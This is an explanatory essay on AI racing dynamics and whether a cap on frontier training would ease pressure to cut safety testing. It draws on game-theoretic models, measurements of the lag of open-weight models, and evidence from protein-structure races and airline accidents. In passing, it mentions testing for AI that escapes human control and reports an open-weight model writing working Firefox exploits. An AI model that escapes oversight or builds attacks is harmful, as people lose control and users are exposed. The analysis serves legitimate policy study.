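# Would a Limit on Frontier AI Training Ease the Pressure to Race?

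## The AI race and what a limit on frontier training would change

The AI race is the competition among companies, and the governments that back them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. One feared effect is racing pressure, the incentive to give up safety work to avoid falling behind a rival. Safety work includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and testing systems for dangerous behavior before release.

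One proposed remedy is a training limit, meaning any agreed restraint on training frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time, including those their makers have not released. The limit could be a cap on computing power, a pause or a slower schedule. The idea has support inside the industry, where more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

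Anyone can download, run and modify models only some months behind the frontier for free, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers, set during training, that a model runs on). A limit on frontier training would therefore still leave companies with plenty to compete over.

### Where developers compete

Developers build an AI system in stages and can compete at any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, describes the process in detail.

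In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the model learns to predict them. After this stage, the model can continue a half-finished news story, for example, because it has learned the patterns of many others. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

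Post-training makes the raw model useful. A developer might train it further on X-ray images so that it reads scans well, or reward it whenever it solves a mathematics problem correctly. This stage takes less computation and more human labor than pretraining.

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses while it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that replied at once gave an incorrect answer, a sugar cube. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps first, used more computation to test a pencil and a candle before reaching the right answer, a coffee bean.

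Deployment means putting the model to use. A shop may run its customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI company. The AI company may also deploy a model internally, for instance by letting its engineers write code with a model that no customer has seen.

Until recently, most progress came from bigger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use (inference). The effect of a limit would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A cap on the size of pretraining runs would not restrict post-training or inference. A pause on all training of frontier models would also stop post-training, but companies could still spend more on inference and deploy the models they already have.

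### Why a cautious company may cut safety work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, feared that the last phase of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." The charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

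In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. So it meant to be at the front until late in the race, and its promise applied only after that, to a rival whose values it approved of.

A year later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, explained how competition could wear down safety. Companies have ordinary reasons to make safe products, the paper argues, because customers prefer them and they bring fewer lawsuits. A developer without rivals would invest in safety at least as much as those reasons justified. But if there are rivals, and coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its expected place by trimming its testing to move faster. That pushes the others down, which gives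 them a reason to trim their own. When all have done so, the order is much what it was at the start, but every system is riskier. This can happen even if no company is reckless. One that would happily test for six months if everyone did may test for six weeks because it expects that the others won't wait.

Game theorists call the starkest version of this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The illustrative numbers below are one company's payoffs, depending on what it and its rival do.

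| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts tests | 4 | 2 |

The company earns more by cutting testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests fully, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival cuts. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2, although both could have had 3 by testing fully. Trust does not help, because even a company certain that its rival will test fully does better by cutting.

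A shared interest in avoiding disaster can change the companies' incentives. Suppose that cutting tests carries a real chance of an accident that ruins both companies, and that this lowers the payoffs for cutting from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. The company now does best to test if its rival tests (3 against 2) and to cut if its rival cuts (1 against 0), so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival tests, then testing is worth 3*p* on average and cutting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so testing is better when *p* is above one half. This game is known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies test and one in which both cut.

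Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in general form and identify five conditions that favor cooperation. Companies are more likely to hold back when they trust each other, when they gain a lot from all being cautious, when a company loses little by being cautious while its rivals are not, when a company gains little by exploiting a rival's caution, and when all of them suffer badly if nobody is careful.

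Sources disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In 2026, Axios called the companies' predicament a "classic prisoner's dilemma," because any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, because the race would endanger the winner too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

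Much of this disagreement depends on how likely the parties think disaster is. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always cut corners do better than two careful ones unless the accumulated risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent. Two executives facing the same competitor could therefore disagree about whether mutual caution would leave them better off, because they estimate the danger differently.

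A one-round table also leaves out repeated interaction. AI companies launch new models every few months, and one that breaks an understanding with its rivals today can expect them to do the same at the next launch. Askell and colleagues note that repetition generally makes cooperation easier for this reason. They also note that if progress became very fast, the race would be closer to a single round, and the threat of later retaliation would lose its force.

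Reputation matters as well, though perhaps less in AI than elsewhere. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. But buyers of AI have trouble judging how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Companies that agree on how much safety work to do may also be unable to see whether their rivals are keeping to the agreement, since safety work comes in degrees.

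OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the charter's promise to step aside, but *Our principles*, which its chief executive published in April 2026 (Altman, 2026), does not include that promise, a change that Euronews (2026) reported. Altman instead expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further." OpenAI could have kept the earlier promise by itself, but the cooperation it now expects depends on others, which is also how the petitioners of July 2026 saw the matter.

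### How far the free models trail the frontier

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers can often copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. In AI, the size of the leader's advantage depends partly on how soon others can offer the same thing for free.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in overall capability between open-weight and proprietary models as of December 3, 2026. The paper took each leading open-weight model's score on a common capability index and looked back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The main open-weight releases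 since 2024 have usually lagged by roughly two to six months at launch.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. For hacking skills, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a figure in that range. These comparisons all use models that companies have released or shown to testers. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The frontier includes those models, so the true lag is probably longer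 than 93 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose weights their makers keep private. It calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. If the best closed model can do a twelve-hour job, an open-weight model can do one of about seven hours. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a closed model on tasks shorter than that. The same lag in months gives closed models a larger advantage when the frontier moves faster.

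A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In another experiment in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Barry measured, wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It built them from repairs to security flaws, which Firefox's programmers publish before users receive the update.

If a limit had frozen the frontier on December 3 and developers of open-weight models had kept up their pace, they would have matched the best public model in about three months. Assuming a steady pace is generous, though, because some followers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs an existing teacher and cannot by itself advance the frontier, so followers who depend on it might slow down as they approached the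 frozen leaders. If the limit bound the leaders but not the followers, the followers could overtake them, and the leaders would know that when they decided whether to sign.

### Relief, displacement or partial relief

A limit on frontier training might remove the pressure to race, because the reward for racing lies at the frontier. On this view, companies hurry to get capabilities nobody else has, and they won't take risks for capabilities that many suppliers offer cheaply, since those give no one an edge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. It describes a fear among investors that cheap open-weight models will turn models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profits. If only the frontier commands a high price, a company that cannot advance it has much less to gain from shortening its tests. If this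 view is right, we would expect companies to cut tests mainly before launches meant to put them in front, and to take their time over products that merely match a rival's. We would also expect tests to grow longer when frontier work stops for a while.

The same fear can support the opposite conclusion. A laboratory that can no longer sell a better model still has investors to satisfy and customers to keep, and it may compete through post-training, faster answers, lower prices or earlier releases. This shift of competition from a limited activity to an unlimited one is called displacement. A limit might even intensify competition by letting other laboratories catch up with the leader. Askell and colleagues expect close rivals to find cooperation harder, and they cite research on endless technology races in which a leader with a wide margin has less reason to trade safety for speed. Evidence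 for displacement would include serious failures in products that involved no new frontier training, large gains in capability through post-training alone, and arms treaties after which the parties built more of whatever the treaty did not limit. The size of the shift would also matter, since a small increase in rivalry elsewhere would not cancel the benefit of a limit.

Partial relief lies between the two, because a limit may ease only some of the sources of racing pressure. Companies and governments fear that a rival will pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and a limit on frontier training would directly address that fear. Companies also want to keep their customers this quarter, and a limit would do little about that. If partial relief is right, companies under a limit would still rush product launches but would spend more time testing for the gravest dangers, such as help with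 building weapons or AI that escapes human control. If companies under a limit cut those tests to release a product that didn't advance the frontier of capability, that would be strong evidence for displacement.

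## A mathematical model of racing, with and without a training limit

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt take their payoffs as given. To see what a training limit would change, we need to know what determines those payoffs, such as how much speed a company gains by skipping a test and how much it loses by coming second. Formal models of racing use these factors to derive the pressure to skimp on safety.

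### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

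Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters relative to skipping safety precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but nearly always can if they range from 0 to 0.1.

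Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. Now suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

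*s* = *μ*/(2*e*).

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Teams choose lower safety levels when their capabilities are closer together (a smaller *μ*) and when losing is worse for them (a larger *e*).

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weaker team cuts safety more, because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers from its own dangerous AI. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + *e*, and the more capable team always wins. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the larger of two averages two thirds. At full enmity, a team's safety level is half its capability, so the winner's averages one third and the risk of disaster is two thirds. Similarly, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*,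 human participants who were behind leaned more toward the unsafe option, although they also responded to their opponent's last move.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, because a rival that drops every precaution will only draw level. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the leader's average safety level is one third and the risk is again two thirds.

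The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster in other cases:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

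Risk falls when capability counts for more and when enmity is lower. It usually rises with the number of teams, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

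Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a lack of information never makes the race more dangerous in their model. A team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it cuts fewer.

### What free near-frontier models do to the race

Only differences in capability between teams matter in this mathematical model, so a free AI model that helped every team equally would change nothing. In practice, free AI models help the weakest teams most, because those teams can start from something better than they could have built. Suppose this halves the range of capabilities, from *μ* = 2 to *μ* = 1. With two bitter rivals whose capabilities are public, the risk of disaster rises from 42 to 67 percent, because skipping safety work now determines the winner more often. Free AI models may also bring new teams into the race.

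Other models give similar results. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. It also finds that firms can make the opposite mistake and wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is weak, that state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Free AI models make it easier for a state to catch up.

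However, a company that loses the race suffers less if it can soon download a free model nearly as good as the winner's. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that rivals copy, distill and reverse-engineer AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up too. It adds that AI products have few of the network effects that let a pioneer keep its market. In the mathematical model, all of this lowers *e*.

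When capabilities are public, the risk depends only on the ratio of *μ* to *e*. If free models halve both, the risk stays at 42 percent in the example above. Free models make this race more dangerous only if they reduce the gaps between teams by a larger proportion than they reduce the loss from coming second.

Free models probably have little effect on the gaps between the leading companies, which train their own models. A free model three months behind the best public one does not bring OpenAI any closer to Google. Free models could have a larger effect on what these companies stand to lose, if models become the commodity that investors fear. A training limit, by contrast, could let the other leaders catch up with the first, and in this mathematical model that adds danger unless winning also becomes less valuable.

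### Luck, secrecy and the size of the gap

The highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one state's score exceeds another's by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, a 73 percent chance when *m* is 10 and a 99 percent chance when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without bound, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

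More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart ease off, while those that find they are close drop their precautions. The second effect is larger only in decisive races. For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* passes about 6. The earlier warning about information therefore holds in part. Races are safest when states know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but if they already know their own, revealing them to each other often reduces the danger.

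Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. If the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had, the rush might not have happened. In the space race, revealing the two sides' positions had the opposite effect. They were close, and the United States sped up after the launch of the first Soviet satellite made this plain to everyone. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

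They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so all of them are less cautious. For example, if bitter rivals know nothing of their capabilities, and the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's counted. AI resembles the case where the loser's system is also dangerous, because companies that are behind still deploy their models.

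A training limit with inspections would let the parties learn how strong their rivals are. Without any other change, that knowledge would be risky if the leaders turned out to be nearly level in a race where small leads are decisive. It would help if they had been overestimating each other, or if a small lead made little difference to the outcome.

### How much safety costs

How hard it is to make a more capable system safe also matters. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values rather than an equally capable one that is not. Firms in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows as a power *β* of the computing power a firm uses for it. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows as a power *α* of the computing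 power used for safety, but shrinks as performance grows, at a rate *θ*. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves those odds unless the firm puts more computing power into safety.

Jensen and colleagues also find that, for identical firms, making computing power more expensive makes AI safer if and only if *θ* exceeds *α*/*β*. For example, if a firm halves all its computing power and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of (½)^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at one half, a *θ* of 2 improves the odds by about 41 percent. A *θ* of one half worsens them by about 16 percent, because the firm loses more from cutting its safety work than it gains from having a weaker system to control.

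A cap on frontier training would probably be better for safety than a higher price for computing power. A higher price applies to every use, including safety research, whereas a cap can leave safety research unrestricted. Whenever *θ* is positive, holding performance down also makes each unit of safety research produce more safety.

Jensen and colleagues also compare subsidies to stronger and weaker firms. When the safety tax is high, helping the weaker firm catch up tends to worsen corner-cutting, because both firms then have a close rival. A very large subsidy to one firm has the opposite effect, because its rivals can then hardly compete and it can be more careful. Free near-frontier models work like a subsidy for laggards, which is a further reason to worry about them when the safety tax is high. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many settings,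 and did not prove them in general.

In a footnote, they add that the benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, even a firm without serious rivals would have a reason to hurry. A training limit might change the prize, and developers in these models can't move their effort from one kind of progress to another. To study displacement, we need a model that allows both.

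### Two firms under a training cap

The following example is an original illustration, with round numbers that do not estimate anything. Two identical firms compete for a prize *V*. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of total effective effort. Each unit of effort takes *c* away from the firm's safety work, counted in the same units as the prize. If a firm puts in effort *x* and its rival puts in *y*, the firm's expected return is

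*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)². The firm keeps adding effort until this gain has fallen to *c*. Because the firms are identical, *x* equals *y*, the condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = *c*, and each firm's effort is

*x* = *V*/(4*c*).

With a prize of 100 and *c* = 1, each firm puts in 25 units. A 26th unit would raise a firm's chance of winning from 50 percent to just under 51, which is worth slightly less than the unit costs.

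Now suppose a limit caps training effort at 5. The firms may still put effort into post-training, but each unit of it yields only half as much progress. A firm's effective effort, *E*, is then 5 plus half its post-training effort. An extra unit of training would still be worth *V*/(4*E*), so an extra unit of post-training is worth half that, *V*/(8*E*). With a prize of 100, this equals the unit's cost of 1 when *E* is 12.5. Training supplies 5 of the 12.5, so post-training must supply the other 7.5, which takes 15 units. Each firm's total effort is 5 + 15 = 20.

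The cap halves progress, from 25 to 12.5, but cuts the effort that comes at the expense of safety by only a fifth, from 25 to 20.

Suppose, though, that 60 of the 100 came from the hope of a decisive lead, which the limit rules out, and 40 from ordinary business. The limit then reduces the prize to 40, and post-training is worthwhile only until effective effort reaches 40/8 = 5. The permitted training already supplies that much, so post-training falls to zero and each firm's total effort is 5.

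| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | Effort 25, progress 25 | Effort 10, progress 10 |
| Training capped at 5 | Effort 20, progress 12.5 | Effort 5, progress 5 |

Slowing progress and relieving pressure are therefore different effects. Slower progress is still valuable because it gives safety researchers outside the race more time to catch up, but the companies may go on neglecting their own safety work almost as much as before. In the example, the smaller prize relieves far more pressure than the cap does, and would reduce effort from 25 to 10 even without a cap.

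Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that faster development isn't always more dangerous. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market.

A tighter cap can even make matters worse by raising each firm's total effort. As long as firms find post-training worthwhile, they compete until effective effort reaches 12.5, however little training the limit permits. A firm allowed 10 units of training adds 5 of post-training, for a total of 15. A firm allowed 5 units adds 15, for a total of 20. A firm allowed no training puts 25 units into post-training, as much total effort as before the limit. Progress is 12.5 in all three cases. At a prize of 100, the cap that relieves the most pressure is 12.5, the point at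 which post-training stops being worthwhile.

The result also depends on how productive post-training is, and the record of reasoning models offers some evidence about that. If post-training were as productive as training, a cap of 5 would change neither effort nor progress. If it were a quarter as productive, each firm's total effort would fall to 10. If it were a fifth as productive or less, the firms would do no post-training, even for a prize of 100.

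The prize also might not fall as far as 40. If it fell only to 70, each firm would still do 7.5 units of post-training, and its total effort would be 12.5. A limit that shielded the leading firms from new competitors might even make winning more valuable. If the prize rose to 120, each firm's total effort would return to 25.

Without a limit, each firm expects a return of 25, which is half the prize minus its effort. A cap that leaves the prize intact raises this to 30, because both firms waste less effort on outdoing each other. A cap that shrinks the prize to 40 lowers it to 15. Companies that think only of profit should therefore welcome the first cap, which does little for safety, and resist the second, which does a lot. A company's support for a limit is thus weak evidence that the limit would relieve the pressure on it.

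A firm also gains less from breaking the agreement when the prize is smaller. If one firm secretly ignores the cap while its rival keeps to it, the cheater can raise its expected return by at most about 12 when the prize is 100, but by less than 2 when the prize is 40.

### The assumptions behind these numbers

Displacement happens in the example because post-training can substitute for training. *Additive multi-effort contests* (Hausken, 2020) analyzes a wider family of contests in which different kinds of effort add up. If each kind has constant returns, a player uses only the most cost-effective one, so the firms in the example do no post-training until the cap stops them from training more.

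Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, assume instead that effort in one activity multiplies effort in the other, so that each is useless without the other. Suppose that training and post-training matter equally and that each firm puts 12.5 units into each, again 25 in total. If a limit caps training at 5, post-training stays at 12.5 and total effort falls to 17.5. More generally, Arbatskaya and Mialon show that restricting one activity raises effort in the others only if it makes the contest more even. A limit could do this by holding back a strong leader.

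AI development has features of both cases. Post-training requires a pretrained model, so the two are partly complements. But a company under a training limit could keep improving the models it had already pretrained. Displacement would then be strong at first and might weaken as the remaining gains from the old models shrank.

In the example, the two firms together spend half the prize on racing when there is no cap, however large the prize is. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a different kind of contest, in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last and the share of the prize spent on racing grows with the prize. Halving the prize in that contest cuts the cost of racing to a quarter. If safety suffers in the same way, so that the first shortcuts do almost no harm and the last ones do severe harm, shrinking the prize would do even more good than the example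 suggests.

A larger omission is that the firms never face the possibility of an accident that ruins them both, although they do lose some safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest between rivals. A smaller prize affects the contest, but it does not make a company more patient or more concerned about harm to outsiders.

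Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put the shared danger at the center. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at its own steady pace, a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. (These are not the *α* and *β* of Jensen and colleagues.)

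Fudenberg and Koh find two thresholds for the rate of disaster. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a slow pace, because the danger is too small to deter them. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, racing and keeping a slow pace are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In one of their examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races does about 1.5 percent worse than if it had raced. If each expects the other to slow down, both do better by slowing.

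So if the danger is great enough, and the companies believe it is, they could slow down out of self-interest, even if no one reduces the profit from extra capability (*α*). Reducing it would still help. If the rate of disaster is constant once capability outruns safety, a lower *α* reduces both thresholds, so less danger is enough to sustain restraint.

Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before deployment. When *g* is one half, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. They suggest that companies could shorten it by hosting outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests AI models.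 Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that close rivals may race harder when they can see each other. But the states in their model choose their safety level only once, so neither can respond to what the other does. Firms that can respond need to see each other's actions for the threat of retaliation to work.

Another assumption in the example is that only racing reduces safety, so lower profits do no harm in themselves. A real company with thin profits, however, might cut its safety budget even if it had stopped racing.

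## Measured effects of competition in structural biology and airlines

In the racing models, a bigger prize makes competitors less careful, and thin profits might too. Nobody has measured either effect at AI companies, which have no common score for carefulness and no standard count of accidents. Economists have measured the effect of a bigger prize on scientists racing to publish protein structures, and the effect of thin profits on American airlines.

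### The race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists understand diseases and design drugs. They usually grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A team that spends longer on the crystals and the model tends to get a more accurate structure, but another team is then more likely to publish first.

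Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether that risk makes the work worse. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require scientists to deposit their structures, and kept only the first structure of each protein, which left 20,434. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also scores every structure for quality with its own software, so scientists cannot inflate their scores. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the structure fits the tenth of the data that the team had set aside, and how often the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles.

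To estimate which proteins would attract rivals, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain just 18 percent of the variation in citations, but proteins with higher predicted citations were more likely to be contested. A protein at the 90th percentile had about a 10 percent chance of being in a late-stage race between two teams, compared with 6 percent for one at the 10th percentile.

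Teams usually took nearly two years to finish a protein, but they finished the high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner. The quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which means the X-ray data was less sharp by roughly 0.35 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The average structure shows details as small as 2.2 angstroms, and drug designers generally need 2.5 or finer, so a loss of this size can make a structure useless to them.

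Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist to check whether careless scientists prefer famous proteins. The structures of important proteins were still about half a standard deviation worse, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They also adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, in case important proteins are harder to solve. This reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

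### Scientists with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups offer a better test of whether difficulty explains the gap. These publicly funded groups try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible, and publishing first matters less to them. They published 19 percent of their structures in the sample, while other laboratories published 83 percent. If important proteins were just harder, both kinds of laboratory should do worse on them by the same amount. They did not, as this comparison of high-potential with low-potential proteins shows:

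| | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to finished structure | 2.5 months shorter | Nearly 2 months longer | Over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

On the least important proteins, the two kinds of laboratory produced work of about the same quality. The gap grew as the proteins became more attractive to rivals, as we would expect if competition caused it. Hill and Stein treat the difference of 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect, because structural-genomics groups may feel some pressure to publish too. The estimate assumes that the proteins' hidden difficulty rises with their importance at the same rate in both groups. This is plausible but not certain, because structural-genomics groups work on smaller and simpler proteins on average.

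Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. People with a rival may mostly work harder, or they may not like to admit that they would skip checks. When Hill and Stein put the same questions to more than 8,000 researchers in other fields as well, a rival shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them.

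The reward for finishing first, which causes this rushing, is fairly modest. Hill and Stein measured it in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). Projects that come second are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's research magazine.

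Later teams eventually repair most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, but the first improvement takes about three years on average and usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid such races. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others would usually let that team finish. OpenAI's charter contained a similar promise to stop competing with a project that was close to success. The biologists' custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result.

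### Airline profits and accidents

A smaller prize could weaken safety if it also means smaller profits. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) draws on several economic theories of why a struggling company might neglect safety. It may be unable to borrow money for training or new equipment. If it is close to bankruptcy, its owners have little left to lose from a disaster, because limited liability protects the rest of their wealth. And if customers can't see how safe its product is, the company can save money on safety now and lose its reputation only later.

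Rose looked for this effect in the records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and any change that affected all airlines in the same year.

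An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the average accident rate of the early 1980s. The estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a link that strong slightly less than one time in ten. But the estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so the link cannot arise merely because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

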